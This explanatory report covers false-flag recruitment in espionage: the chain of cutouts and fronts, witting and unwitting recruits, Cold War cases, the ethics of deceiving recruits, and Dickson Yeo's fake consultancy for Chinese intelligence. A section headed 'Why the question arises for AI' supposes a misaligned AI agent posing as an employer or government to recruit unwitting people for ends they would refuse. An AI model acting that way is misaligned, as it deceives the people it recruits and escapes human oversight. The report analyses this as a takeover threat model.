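# False-flag recruitment and fake consultancies: how recruiters hide whom they serve, and whether an AI could do the same

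## What is false-flag recruitment?

False-flag recruitment is an espionage technique in which a recruiter wins a person's cooperation while lying about who will benefit from it. An official who would never help a hostile state may well help an ally, an employer or a university, so the recruiter claims to represent one of those. Intelligence services used the method during the Cold War, and police forces use it to catch people who are willing to spy. In June 2026, the security services of five countries warned of a version that uses job websites.

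Every case involves three parties. The principal is the party the recruiter really serves, and it receives what the recruit provides. The recruiter approaches and directs the recruit, and may be an intelligence officer, a hired go-between or, conceivably, an AI. The recruit is the person whose cooperation the recruiter seeks. Intelligence manuals call that person an agent or an asset, but this report uses "recruit" because "agent" now also means software that pursues a task over many steps.

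Official definitions of false-flag recruitment differ in scope. Mark L. Reagan, a retired US Army colonel, collected several in his 2014 glossary, *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals*. Most cover only people who believe they are cooperating with one country's intelligence service but are in fact cooperating with another's. Reagan also includes a passage from the memoir of Duane Clarridge, a former CIA officer, who wrote that the Israelis had often impersonated CIA officers when trying to recruit Arabs. In that example, the recruit knows he is passing information to a foreign service but is wrong about which one. An April 2008 lexicon that Reagan quotes has a much broader definition, which covers any recruitment in which someone claims to work for one entity but works for another, even if neither is a state.

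Whether the recent warnings are about false-flag recruitment depends on the choice between the two. On 3 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published a joint bulletin about China's military intelligence services. They warned that Chinese officers were posing as online recruiters and consultants for fake "cover companies" outside China, according to Wired-Gov's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026). These supposed employers advertise for foreign policy and defence analysts, then press the successful candidates for unpublished information, whether or not it is classified. They do not specify which clients want it, according to UK Defence Journal's *Five Eyes warn of Chinese spies posing as job recruiters* (2026). China denies all of this, and a spokesperson for its embassy in the UK called the allegation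 "entirely fabricated", according to Global Times' *Chinese embassy spokesperson strongly condemns UK intelligence agency* (2026).

If the five agencies are right, a candidate who answered such an advertisement believed they were working for a consultancy when they were serving an army. The narrow definition excludes this case because the candidate did not think they were helping any intelligence service, friendly or hostile. The wide definition is the useful one because it includes it. In false-flag recruitment, then, the recruiter leads the recruit to believe they are working for someone other than the real principal.

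That definition also covers stings by law enforcement. American investigators sometimes pose as operatives of a foreign power to find out whether a suspect has spied or intends to, and Reagan cites the FBI's case against Stewart Nozette as a success. The principal in such a sting is the FBI. The historian Nigel West, whom Reagan quotes, calls this a risky last resort for suspects who investigators know have spied but believe are inactive. The offer of new work may produce enough evidence for a conviction, or may frighten the suspect into doing something incriminating.

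### False-flag attacks and ordinary cover

A false-flag recruiter deceives people to get work from them. Most people know the phrase "false flag" from attacks, where the deception is meant to shift blame. It goes back to naval warfare, in which ships hid or changed their flags to pass for someone else's. ClearanceJobs' *False Flag Attacks Resurface in Cyber Warfare* (2021) describes the modern pattern, in which country X attacks country Z with the tactics and equipment of country Y, so that Y gets the blame and X keeps its freedom to act elsewhere. X wants nothing from the victim and onlookers it deceives except a mistaken accusation.

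The two can occur in the same operation. A service can recruit citizens of a country while posing as a rival's service, and then expose them. It has deceived the recruits about whom they served, and their government blames the rival for subverting its people.

Ordinary cover is easier to confuse with false-flag recruitment, since both involve an invented job. In the definitions that Reagan collects, cover is a protective guise that conceals a person's or organisation's link to secret activity. Practitioners distinguish "cover for status", which explains why an officer lives in a country, from "cover for action", which explains why the officer is doing a particular thing there. Richard Sorge, who reported to Moscow from Tokyo before and during the Second World War, had cover for status as a German journalist.

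This sort of cover is meant to deceive the police, the neighbours and the host government, but it need not deceive the recruit. For example, an intelligence officer might work at an embassy under the title of trade attaché. If she tells a recruit which service she belongs to and he agrees to help it, she is using cover but not a false flag. If she tells him that she secretly works for a third country, she is using both. Whether a recruitment is false-flag depends on who the recruit believes, when he agrees to help, will receive the information he provides.

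American doctrine distinguishes clandestine operations, which hide the operation itself, from covert ones, which hide the sponsor. False-flag recruitment is covert in an unusual way, because it hides its sponsor even from the person doing the work. This takes a special arrangement, which is the chain described below.

### What a recruiter can hide

A recruiter can hide who the work is for, that it is intelligence work, and what it will be used for. Recruiters usually hide all three together, but a recruit can be wrong about one and right about the others. Three invented cases show this.

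In false-flag recruitment, the recruiter misrepresents his principal, the party he works for. For example, an engineer passes radar drawings to a man she believes is an officer of an allied service, when he actually works for a hostile one.

A recruiter can hide the nature of the work. For example, a translator might help a foreign embassy's cultural attaché list scientists for a lecture series, unaware that the attaché is an intelligence officer choosing whom to approach.

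The purpose: a geographer secretly surveys bridges for a foreign army that says it is planning relief convoys, when it is planning an invasion.

Only the engineer is a clear case of false-flag recruitment. The geographer knows whom he serves. The translator is a borderline case because he is right about the country he is working for but wrong about the department, and whether that counts as a different principal depends on how finely one divides a state. The recruits will also behave differently. The engineer will be careful because she knows she is breaking the law. The translator has no reason to be careful and may mention the lecture series to a colleague, which endangers the attaché if the colleague is suspicious but helps if the colleague also thinks it is innocent.

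A fake consultancy can hide all three facts at once. The analyst who writes for it doesn't know that the client is a foreign intelligence service, believes the work is commercial research, and assumes an investor will read it. An analyst who discovers one of these facts can still be wrong about the others. For example, an analyst who works out that the client must be a government may still think the reports are background reading for diplomats.

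### The chain from principal to recruit

Between the principal and the recruit there is often a good deal of distance. In its full form the chain looks like this:

principal → intermediary → persona → front → recruit

An intermediary is a person placed between the principal and the recruit. Intelligence officers call this a "cutout", which the US military defines, in a passage Reagan reproduces, as an intermediary or device that removes the need for direct contact between members of a clandestine organisation. A persona is an invented or stolen personal identity. A front is a real or invented organisation that gives the recruiter an innocent identity, such as the "cover companies" in the Five Eyes bulletin. Many cases lack one or more of these links. For example, an officer who meets a recruit in a café and lies only about his nationality has no intermediary and no front.

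A hypothetical case, though, can include them all. A military intelligence service wants to know how a foreign navy maintains its submarines. One of its officers pays a businessman abroad to find experts. The businessman writes to a retired naval engineer under the name of a fictitious woman at a fictitious consultancy. The engineer sees only a polite message from a consultant and doesn't know that the businessman or the officer is involved.

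Everyone in that chain may be unwitting. The officer may have told the businessman that he represents a trade association. The businessman may have hired a student to answer the messages, and the student may think the consultancy is real. If the persona borrows a living woman's name and photograph, she does not know she is involved. If the front is a real organisation, most of its staff may be doing honest work there. A courier, in the Air Force definition that Reagan quotes, may or may not know what they are carrying. Other intermediaries know whom they serve, as did Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who ran a fake consulting firm for Chinese intelligence.

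The principal is protected when people in the chain don't know whom they are working for. The Air Force's definition of a cutout gives its purpose as "compartmentation and security", meaning that people who have never met cannot identify one another. A recruit who asks the student who the client is will get a sincere but false answer. A recruiter's good faith shows only what that recruiter believes, and someone further up the chain may have deceived them.

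### Witting, unwitting and the state between

Intelligence services call a person "witting" or "unwitting" depending on what the person knows, but the official definitions blur two kinds of knowledge. In the US military's dictionary, according to Reagan, a witting person is aware of a fact and also of its connection to intelligence activities. Other American documents define a witting person as one who knows that the US government is behind the activity. The engineer with the radar drawings is witting by the military's definition, since she knows that she is dealing in intelligence, but she would be unwitting under a definition based on the sponsor. It is clearer to define the words by knowledge of the principal alone, so that a witting recruit knows who the real principal is and an unwitting one does not. The engineer is then unwitting, although she knows she is a spy.

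Some recruits are neither clearly witting nor clearly unwitting. Suppose an analyst has written four reports for a consultancy that pays generously for what he delivers. The consultancy still hasn't named its client, and its latest request is for what his former colleagues are saying in private. He has begun to think that a government may be behind it and has a fair idea which one, but he does not ask. He is not witting, because he does not know, but calling him unwitting seems too kind.

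This half-knowledge can last for a long time because it suits both parties. The recruiter never has to confess anything, and the recruit keeps the money and can truthfully say that nobody told him. It is also hard to detect, because an analyst who suspects may leave the same messages and invoices as one who has noticed nothing. An investigator has to infer the difference from conduct, such as whether the analyst ever asked for the client's name or hid the work from his employer. The same recruit can also go gradually from innocent to uneasy to witting.

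### Why the question arises for AI

Everything so far assumes a human principal, usually a state. A misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could face the same problem. An AI agent, a system that works through a task over many steps with tools such as email, browsers and payments, can do a great deal from a computer. But it cannot do physical work or walk past a guard into a laboratory or data centre, and it has no legal standing to sign a lease or hold a licence in its own name. If its aims required any of those things, and no robot or automated service could supply them, it would need people. Some might help it knowingly, for money or out of conviction, but most would presumably refuse if they knew what was asking and why. A hostile intelligence service has the same problem when it needs an engineer who would never knowingly work for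 it. The service gets around this by hiding its identity, and an AI might do the same. How likely an AI is to be in this situation is part of the wider debate about AI takeover.

An AI could serve as the recruiter or as the principal. If a state or a criminal group used one as its recruiter, to write the messages and keep up the persona, the principal would still be human, and an investigator who followed the chain upwards would eventually reach somebody to arrest. But the AI could also be the principal itself, and perhaps the recruiter too, with nobody above the recruit who knows what is going on. The investigator might then find only people as unwitting as the recruit.

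The question is how easily an AI could pose as an employer, a researcher or a government to get people to help it, and which checks would expose it. The answer has to begin with human recruiters, because court files, official warnings and published research contain a long record of how their deception works and how it fails.

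## Why does hiding the real principal make people cooperate?

Around 1960, the KGB offered an adviser in the Austrian president's office money for information, and he refused. The KGB had almost given up on him when it learned that he was a German nationalist who had opposed Hitler and wanted Austria to rejoin Germany. It approached him again, this time posing as the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, and he accepted. The story comes from a 1965 KGB training manual, which The Interpreter's *How a Soviet Triple Agent Recruited New Spies in the West* (2020) made public. The adviser's name in the manual, Hans Adolf Baumgarten, is probably a pseudonym.

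This case isolates the effect of a flag better than most, because Baumgarten turned down the Soviet Union and then worked for it without knowing. But the approach also changed. The first offer was a plain cash deal. The second recruiter, code-named Safo, arranged to meet Baumgarten at a ski resort, befriended him, published his information in a West German newspaper and paid him a modest fee for it, all before asking him to spy. Nobody can check the account, because the names are false. The Interpreter considers a fabrication unlikely, since the KGB wrote the manual only for its own trainees. That is a fair point, but training manuals tend to feature cases that worked.

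The ethicist David Perry (1995), in *Repugnant Philosophy*, calls false-flag recruitment "essentially a con game". The recruiter learns what a person is loyal to, then invents a story that won't trouble his conscience or make him suspicious. Perry quotes Miles Copeland, a former CIA officer, who wrote that a recruiter whose target hates Americans can claim to act for the French, the British or a crusading newspaperman. The false flag used on Baumgarten appealed to a loyalty he already had, while others make the act itself look less serious.

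### A banker instead of a foreign power

John Herbert King was a cipher clerk in the British Foreign Office, where he encoded and decoded telegrams. In the mid-1930s he was temporarily posted to Geneva with the British delegation to the League of Nations, and he was short of money. Spartacus Educational's *John Herbert King* quotes the writer Gary Kern, who describes King as having no pension and poor prospects. Henri Pieck, a Dutchman who secretly worked for Soviet intelligence, identified King as a potential spy and recruited him under a pretence, according to the catalogue of The National Archives in London. Pieck told King that the material was for a Dutch banker.

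A banker has an obvious reason to want early news of diplomacy and to pay for it. King can hardly have thought he was allowed to sell telegrams, since his job was to keep them secret. But he could think of it as selling tips to a businessman, which is much less serious than betraying his country to Moscow. The false flag also explained the payments, which King, who needed money, would otherwise have had to wonder about.

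He supplied Foreign Office telegrams from 1935 to 1937. Coldspur's *Two Cambridge Spies* recounts that Walter Krivitsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who had defected, later named him as a spy. In October 1939 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The Foreign Office did not publicly admit the case until 17 years after his arrest, according to *SPY IN FOREIGN OFFICE*, a press report in Papers Past.

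No spymaster's reputation depends on this story, and the dates and prison sentence come from the catalogue entry for MI5's own file. What King believed is less certain. Facing prison, he had good reason to say he had believed the banker, and he needed money so badly that he might have knowingly sold the telegrams to Moscow.

### Flags that fit a loyalty

Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service for 33 years, wrote in his memoir that one of his officers posed as a Dane to win over a West German woman working at NATO. Denmark belonged to the alliance, so as far as she knew, whatever she gave him would stay among allies. But she was a devout Catholic and felt guilty, so Wolf's service staged a confession with another officer playing the priest. *Cold War Spy Stories from Eastern Europe* (University of Nebraska Press, 2019) instead describes the ceremony as a sham wedding,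 held because she felt guilty about living with a man outside marriage. Either way, the Danish identity satisfied her loyalty to the alliance but did not ease her religious guilt, so the service added a second false identity and kept her as a source.

Wolf's account deserves some skepticism. He says it was natural that single men working in West Germany fell in love, but University of Nebraska Press points out that he omits how his service trained these men and sent them after lonely women. He also seems amused by the episode of the priest. Time called the memoir "fundamentally unrevealing". By then Wolf was making his living from books, and he told a court that he worked as an author, according to The New York Review of Books. A story about a false priest could help sell a memoir. The general pattern has some support elsewhere, since SPYSCAPE reports that several West German secretaries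 thought the documents they gave to East Germany were going to peace groups.

The KGB relied on a different loyalty in Operation Scorpion. Yuri Drozdov, the general who ran it, described it in a memoir for colleagues and then to the German magazine Focus. Espionage History Archive's *Operation Scorpion* (2015) contains a translation of the 1995 Focus article. At the end of the 1960s, the KGB wanted to replace Heinz Felfe, a valuable source inside the BND whom the West Germans had caught. It knew that the BND had hired many veterans of Nazi intelligence and that some people there still believed in a Greater Germany.

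In 1970 a KGB man calling himself Hans Puschke began a romance with Heidrun Hofer, a 30-year-old BND secretary whose father had been a captain in the Wehrmacht, Hitler's armed forces. Puschke told her he had joined a group of former Wehrmacht officers in South America who planned to found a right-wing conservative organisation in Germany. He said information from BND headquarters would be useful to them. Hofer gave him West German crisis plans, missile positions and secret NATO plans.

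She also helped the KGB identify colleagues who might join such a group. In 1972 one of them, an officer of about 35 whose father had held a senior rank in the Wehrmacht, travelled to Innsbruck to meet "Baron von Höhenstein", supposedly just back from exile in South America. The baron was Drozdov, who spoke fluent German and had taken acting courses. He recalled that the officer was visibly proud to belong to a circle of conspirators. When they parted, the baron sent his warm regards to the officer's father. Drozdov said this recruit, whom the KGB called D-104, enabled it to learn exactly what the BND knew about the Soviet army and economy.

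A defector's tip led to Hofer's arrest in December 1976. During questioning at police headquarters in Munich, she jumped from a sixth-floor window. She was badly injured and never stood trial. The BND thought she was an East German spy. The KGB disbanded the officers' club soon afterwards. Drozdov said in 1995 that nobody had yet exposed D-104.

Hofer's arrest is documented, but the only evidence for D-104 is Drozdov's word. A former CIA specialist suggested to Focus that the old KGB men might be taking revenge on the BND or trying to destroy somebody in it, and a story about an undiscovered traitor would serve both purposes. Drozdov maintained that Hofer had only ever been there to protect the real source. That may be true, but it also lets Drozdov present the loss of a recruit as part of the plan.

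During the war, Britain also posed as Nazi Germany to deceive people who wanted Germany to win. MI5 had a London bank clerk, code-named Jack King, pose as a Gestapo agent among British Nazis, as The Irish Times' *The spy who came in from the bank* reports. They gave him secrets about the jet engine and anti-radar technology to pass to Berlin, which never received them. MI5 learned little from the secrets because they were already British, but the deception was useful because it kept them from reaching Germany.

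### The disputed Jundallah case

In January 2012, the historian Mark Perry reported in Foreign Policy (*Israeli Spies Claim To Be American*) that officers of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had allegedly posed as CIA officers to recruit members of Jundallah, a Sunni extremist group based in Pakistan. The US government blames Jundallah for assassinating Iranian officials and killing civilians. The Mossad officers reportedly carried American passports and plenty of US dollars, and held some of the meetings in London. The report does not describe what the recruits thought, but a militant who wanted to fight Iran could probably accept American help more easily than Israeli help, which he would have struggled to justify to his comrades.

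Mark Perry's sources did not know whether the recruitment was still going on, and he wrote that no evidence connected Jundallah with the recent killings of Iranian scientists. It is therefore unclear what the Mossad gained, if anything. The sources were two serving American intelligence officers and four retired ones, all anonymous. They described internal memos from the last years of George W. Bush's presidency, which one of the officers had read. According to the memos, an investigation into accusations that the CIA was supporting Jundallah concluded that it was not.

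A senior Israeli official called the story "absolute nonsense", according to emptywheel's *The False Flag Waves in the Fog*. The official argued that if it were true, Meir Dagan, who headed the Mossad at the time, would never have set foot in Washington again. That argument is weak, since governments often keep receiving people who have angered them. After WBUR (2012) interviewed Mark Perry, a listener objected that Perry had past ties with Palestinians and was biased against Israel. Six sources are a good number for a report of this kind, but without the memos a reader has only the sources' word against Israel's, so the case remains an allegation.

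### What the lie costs the recruiter

A false flag limits what a recruiter can ask for. Baumgarten believed he was working for Bonn, so Safo could only request what Bonn might plausibly want, which was information about Austria's dealings with the Eastern Bloc. Moscow had little need for that. It wanted to know about Austria's dealings with the West, but a man who thought he was helping West Germany would have found such questions very strange.

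The service that a recruiter pretends to represent may also try to recruit the same person. Safo had a second job with the BND, which did not know that he served Moscow, and it ordered him to recruit Baumgarten, who already thought he was reporting to the BND. If Safo had obeyed, the BND would have received Baumgarten's reports. To keep up the deception, Safo secretly recorded their conversations, cut the tape so that Baumgarten seemed to refuse indignantly, and sent it to the head of the BND as proof that the recruitment had failed.

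In the end the KGB decided to tell Baumgarten the truth. For months Safo pretended to lose faith in West Germany, feigning black moods and drunkenness and complaining that former Nazis were returning to power there. This weakened Baumgarten's convictions but didn't overturn them, so the KGB played him the doctored tapes. It used the evidence of his treason to force him to continue, and he gave in bitterly.

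Discovery did not end his cooperation, but it changed his reason for cooperating. By the time a recruit learns the truth, he has usually done something he can be punished for, so the recruiter can pressure him to continue, but he loses his enthusiasm. James McCargar, a former intelligence officer whom David Perry quotes, considered compulsion "a very limited technique" because a recruit under pressure will not make full use of his skills. D-104 also learned whom he was serving, well before Hofer's arrest according to Drozdov. The KGB told him that nothing would happen to him if he kept quiet.

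The KGB's own figures suggest that false flags were uncommon, at least in one region. A secret 1988 study examined how to reach the staff of American embassies and other offices in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia. KGB stations there used false flags very rarely, according to The Interpreter's *Notes on False Flags in US Institutions in North Africa* (2018), even though they were the obvious method where it was "extremely rare" to find a useful official with any sympathy for the Soviet Union. Soviet officers personally brought in more than 80 per cent of the network's recruits in 1980–83, and go-betweens only 15 per cent. It took two or three years to find and train a go-between who could maintain a false identity, and he also needed a cover story for his wife to explain his evenings out.

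The recruiter might also lie to the KGB. One local businessman, posing as the representative of a European firm, was getting information from an American secretary who needed money. He falsely reported that they were lovers. When she had the prospect of a good marriage, she lost interest in him and the operation collapsed. According to *Observations on Double Agent*, an article in a CIA journal, deceiving someone into thinking he serves an adversary while he is damaging it takes manipulation "of the highest order", and agents deceived this way are extremely rare. The famous cases probably make the method look more common and easier than it was.

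When it did work, the false flag could protect the principal even after the operation was discovered. The 1988 study describes an officer in a North African country's counter-intelligence service who secretly worked for the KGB. He recruited a technician at the American consulate in the name of his own service. Local employees tended to accept such approaches as unavoidable, so the officer did not need a recruit who sympathized with the service. The Americans eventually found what the technician had helped to hide in the building, but could not connect it with Moscow. The technician never gave the officer away because he feared what the local service would do to him.

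Borrowing a real state's name also exposes that state to the consequences. Mark Perry's sources said the Jundallah affair had damaged the Bush administration's fragile relations with Pakistan and invited attacks on Americans. One source said Bush "went absolutely ballistic" when officials briefed him. An invented principal, such as a club of exiled officers or a banker nobody has met, has no government that could complain.

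### Does the deception wrong the recruit?

People who cooperate under a false flag do so willingly, and may know that they risk punishment. David Perry argues that their consent is only superficial, because most would refuse if they knew who was receiving the information. King agreed only to help a banker, which is no evidence that he would have agreed to help Stalin.

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. Nobody threatened Hofer to recruit her. Puschke gave her reasons to help that she cared about, but they were false, so she couldn't judge what he was really asking her to do. Filip Scherf (2026), in *Responsible Peacemakers*, describes this kind of deception as arranging circumstances so that people act on the deceiver's wishes instead of their own will.

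The philosopher Cécile Fabre's *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* is the fullest defence of such methods. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that deception and manipulation are justified only as a means of preventing violations of fundamental rights, and only when they are necessary, effective and proportionate. In a short piece about the book, Fabre (2022) gives the example of Operation Bodyguard, in which the Allies misled Germany's leaders about when and where they would invade Western Europe. MI5's false Gestapo man fits her conditions well, but the seduction of Hofer is hard to justify under them because it protected no obvious fundamental right.

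Bodyguard is easier to justify than most recruitments, because it deceived the commanders of an army that would have used the truth to kill people. A cipher clerk or a secretary threatens nobody, and the recruiter puts them in danger. Fabre, who thinks spying is sometimes a duty as well as permissible, has a possible answer. If an official in a murderous regime already ought to hand over its plans, a lie that gets him to do so wrongs him less than it would wrong someone with no such duty. This would apply to some recruits, but certainly not to everyone in the cases above.

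Another defence of the lie is that it can protect the recruit. Someone who doesn't know the real principal cannot name it under interrogation, and may be calmer at work, which makes discovery less likely. David Perry recounts a story about confidence from Harry Rositzke, a former CIA officer, though it involved no false flag. A double agent was afraid to meet his KGB handler, so the CIA gave him a lie-detector test and then showed him somebody else's better results. The trick may have helped him get through the meeting, but it also used false information about his chances to get him to go.

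The same doubt applies to false flags. A recruit who thinks he is helping a banker considers the risks of helping a banker, and may be far less careful than someone who knows he is spying for Moscow. If the recruiter only wanted to keep the recruit safe, he could decline to say whom he served. He names a false principal because the recruit would otherwise refuse, so any protection is a side effect. Protection is most convincing as a defence when the recruit supports the cause and would be glad, on learning the truth, that nobody had told him.

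Scherf doubts that Fabre's conditions can guide working officers. He argues that a strict reading would end most espionage, which usually concerns threats that are distant or may never arise, while a loose one would allow almost anything, since nearly any secret might someday help protect somebody's rights. Fabre accepts part of this, and writes that much of what intelligence agencies do is quite possibly wrong by her standard. *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Informer* accepts her conditions for recruiting people by deception, but notes that the targets are now often armed groups rather than states. Jundallah is such a group, and if the report is true, its members were deceived about whose war they were fighting. Anyone applying Fabre's conditions to that case would have to weigh the deaths those members might cause as well as the wrong done to them.

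## How did Dickson Yeo's fake consulting firm work?

Most of the evidence about Baumgarten and D-104 comes from the service that deceived them. The evidence is firmer for Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who recruited Americans for Chinese intelligence. In July 2020 he and American prosecutors agreed on the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, which Yeo signed as part of his guilty plea. He was about to face a judge, so lying was riskier for him than for a retired spymaster writing a memoir. The statement is incomplete, because the parties included only enough to prove the offence and noted that they knew more. Much of it also seems to come from Yeo himself, who was hoping for a short sentence.

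### Yeo's own recruitment

In 2015, while Yeo was a doctoral student in public policy at the National University of Singapore, he travelled to Beijing to give a talk on Southeast Asian politics. Afterwards, several people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. They used false names but did not hide that they worked for the Chinese government, and one said that he and his own boss belonged to the country's main intelligence unit.

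Yeo's career as a recruiter therefore began with a mild false flag aimed at him. He carried on after he saw through the lie, so it did not have to last long. He did refuse to sign a contract with the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, but he kept working for the operative who had asked him to sign it. The statement does not include a reason for his refusal.

Singapore's Internal Security Department, which also investigated Yeo, dates the first contact slightly earlier, to 2015. According to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Dickson Yeo* (2021), the department found that his handlers contacted him through a professional networking site and then invited him to an academic symposium abroad, where they asked him to write reports. The department does not name the foreign state. If the symposium was the Beijing talk, the invitation was part of the recruitment. Yeo later used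 the same kind of site to look for Americans.

Bilahari Kausikan, a retired Singaporean diplomat, suggested instead that Yeo's doctoral supervisor, Huang Jing, had recruited him. Singapore had expelled Huang in 2017, accusing him of trying to influence its foreign policy for a government it did not identify. Huang called Kausikan's suggestion "nonsense", according to the South China Morning Post's *Singaporean Dickson Yeo gets 14-month prison term in US*. Nothing in the statement of offense supports the suggestion.

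Accounts of his motives differ too. His lawyer, Michelle Peterson, told the court that he was broke and "floundering in his academic pursuits", and that the Chinese had shown him more respect than academia had. Prosecutors wrote that he had conceded sharing China's goal of reducing American influence, according to their sentencing memorandum, quoted in *Jun Wei Yeo (a.k.a. Dickson Yeo)* by the Center for Immigration Studies, an advocacy group. Both sides were arguing over the length of his sentence, and their accounts are compatible. Yeo told the judge "I am sympathetic to China's position", according to Associated Press' *Singapore man sentenced to prison for spying for China in US*.

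Yeo's handlers wanted non-public information about politics, economics and diplomacy, which they called "scuttlebutt". They asked first about Southeast Asia and later mostly about the United States. In a private hotel room, one of the three people meeting Yeo told him to find out about the US Department of Commerce, artificial intelligence and the trade war between the US and China. He met one handler 19 or 20 times and another about 25 times, all in China, where officials regularly took him out of the customs queue to hide his visits. More than once, all his contacts gave him exactly the same task. He concluded that a central authority in Beijing was sending out the questions, but he was well down the chain and could only guess.

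By then Yeo was an intermediary who knew his principal. The people he went on to recruit did not.

### The firm with a borrowed name

Around 2018, one of the operatives told Yeo to create a fake consulting company and advertise jobs on a job-search website. Yeo gave it the name of a prominent American firm that handles public and government relations. An applicant who searched for the name online would presumably have found the real firm.

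The statement of offense does not name the firm. ClearanceJobs' *Chinese Intel Addicted to LinkedIn* (2020), by the former CIA officer Christopher Burgess, identifies it as "Resolute Consulting". Its website gave a Gmail address, a Singapore mobile number and a link to Yeo's own LinkedIn profile as contact details. According to the site, the firm had grown out of a "brain-storm between multiple parties in Singapore and Shanghai". Burgess writes that Yeo was the only Singaporean party and that the people in Shanghai were Chinese intelligence. Anyone who studied the site, rather than just recognising the firm's name, would have found little sign of a prominent American consultancy.

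Yeo recruited under his own name, and much of what he told people about himself was true. He was a visiting scholar at George Washington University in 2019, he had worked at an institute of Beijing University from 2016, and he published articles on China, including one in the defence journal Breaking Defense, according to The Washington Times (2020). A background check would have shown that he was a real academic with an open interest in China. His background made him more convincing than an invented consultant would have been, and gave him an innocent explanation for his trips to Beijing.

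Other people vouched for Yeo's business. On LinkedIn, someone who was apparently Norwegian recommended him as "professional, timely, and precise in describing the client's objectives". A former fellow student in Singapore admired the consulting business Yeo had built while working on his doctorate. ClearanceJobs contacted both and learned nothing more, so it is unclear what work, if any, either had done for him. If they were sincere, they unknowingly helped make a front look like a real business.

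Yeo told investigators that the advertisement brought in more than 400 résumés, 90 per cent of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances. He forwarded the ones he thought would interest an operative. The statement attributes these figures to Yeo, but *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*, a U.S. Department of Justice press release, presents the 90 per cent as fact. Yeo would normally have known about a clearance only if the applicant mentioned it. The share is startlingly high, but the advertisement's wording is not public. If it asked for experience that only government work provides, most replies would naturally have come from people with clearances.

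The résumés were useful even if nobody ever wrote a report. A résumé can show where a person works and what they work on, and sending it to a stranger suggests that they want a new job or extra money. Burgess thinks Chinese intelligence probably compared the applications with the personnel records that hackers stole from the US Office of Personnel Management in a breach disclosed in 2015. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence, and the court record contains none.

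### The site that kept suggesting names

Yeo also found people without using the fake firm. He searched a professional networking site for Americans whose job descriptions suggested access to non-public information, and wrote to them directly. Prosecutors did not name the site, but press reports identified it as LinkedIn. Once he had contacted a few people, the site began to suggest others, and he checked the suggestions almost every day. He called the algorithm relentless and told investigators that using it felt almost like an addiction.

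Software that suggests professional contacts helps people meet others in their field. Yeo's existing contacts made it look as if he worked in American defence and foreign policy, so the software suggested more people in those fields. This automated some of the search for potential recruits that an intelligence service would otherwise do by hand. Yeo still had to find out in conversation who was unhappy or short of money.

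State Department officials, former military commanders and Pentagon specialists on China joined Yeo's network. Several told the Financial Times, in an article that BusinessDay republished, that they had accepted his requests without thinking. Each acceptance may have made the next more likely, because people are less wary of a stranger who is connected to people they know.

The same article describes a security specialist at an American air base who corresponded with Yeo for five years by message and telephone without ever meeting him. Yeo told him he was doing consulting work in Asia, mostly with the Japanese and "to some degree with clients in China". Yeo's academic hopes and family troubles made an impression on the specialist, who agreed to write a report about soft power, a country's ability to attract others instead of forcing them. He never delivered the report and took no money, but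 he was still useful to Yeo because he endorsed him on LinkedIn in at least eight categories, including diplomacy and government relations. All this comes from an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter, who may have wanted to show the specialist in a good light.

In late 2018, Yeo also contacted Stephen Preston, a retired Army counterintelligence officer who was then a graduate student at Rice University. Preston later published a cautionary account on LinkedIn, describing Yeo as eccentric, with a stilted and unpolished manner. Yeo does not seem to have been an especially smooth recruiter, but he still succeeded with some people.

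### Three recruits

Yeo's handlers taught him to find out whether a potential recruit was dissatisfied at work, short of money or supporting children, and whether the two of them got on well. The three recruits in the statement of offense had each told Yeo about a problem of this kind. He told recruits that their reports were for clients in Asia and did not mention the Chinese government.

The first was a civilian with a high-level clearance who worked for the Air Force on the F-35B, a fighter aircraft. Yeo contacted him through the networking site in about 2015, about three years before the fake firm existed. The man confided that he had money troubles. He agreed to write a report, whose subject is not public, and separately told Yeo what Japan's purchase of the F-35 might mean for the region. Yeo wrote up the information about Japan himself and sent it to his handlers. The statement doesn't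 mention any payment to this man, although ClearanceJobs reports that each of the three was paid $2,000.

The second, an Army officer at the Pentagon, answered the job advertisement. Yeo replied through a social networking app and later met him several times in the United States. They got on well, and the officer told Yeo that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised him. Yeo asked him to write reports for clients in Korea and other Asian countries, but did not tell him that they would go to a foreign government. The officer wrote about how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. Yeo paid at least $2,000 for this work into the officer's wife's bank account.

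That payment is odd because a consultancy would normally pay the person who did the work. Someone who accepts money through a spouse's account may suspect that he shouldn't be earning it. But the couple may have preferred that account, and who suggested the arrangement is not public.

Yeo found the third man, a State Department employee, on the networking site between 2018 and 2019. The man was dissatisfied at work, had money troubles and was worried about his approaching retirement. Yeo paid him $1,000 or $2,000 for a report on a serving member of the US cabinet. The man told Yeo he was afraid of losing his pension if the State Department found out he had provided information. He evidently knew he was breaking a rule, but the statement doesn't show whether he suspected he was working for Beijing.

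Yeo let some of the firm's links to China show. Its website mentioned Shanghai, and the security specialist had heard about clients in China. The essential lie was that ordinary clients, rather than a government, were paying for the reports. That lie would have suited the recruits too, much as the story about the Dutch banker had suited King.

### Why the figures give no success rate

By Yeo's account, at least 360 clearance holders (90 per cent of 400) applied to a company that did not exist. Two of his three recruits never applied to it, so dividing three by 360, which gives about 0.8 per cent, does not measure the firm's success rate. CNN's *Singaporean man pleads guilty to spying for China in the US* wrongly describes the F-35B civilian as someone Yeo recruited through the fake consultancy.

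Only the Army officer came from the pool of applicants. One in 360 is just under 0.3 per cent, but that isn't a success rate either. Calculating one would require knowing how many applicants Yeo tried to recruit, which might have been 300 or five, and how many agreed in total. The parties offered the three men as examples, in a document that they said left out other facts. Yeo's handlers may also have used the résumés he sent them to approach some applicants, possibly without his knowledge.

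The success rate of Yeo's direct searches can't be calculated, because the number of people he wrote to is not public. The security specialist might count as a fourth case and a partial failure. He might also be the F-35B civilian described differently, since both worked for the Air Force and both seem to have first heard from Yeo in about 2015.

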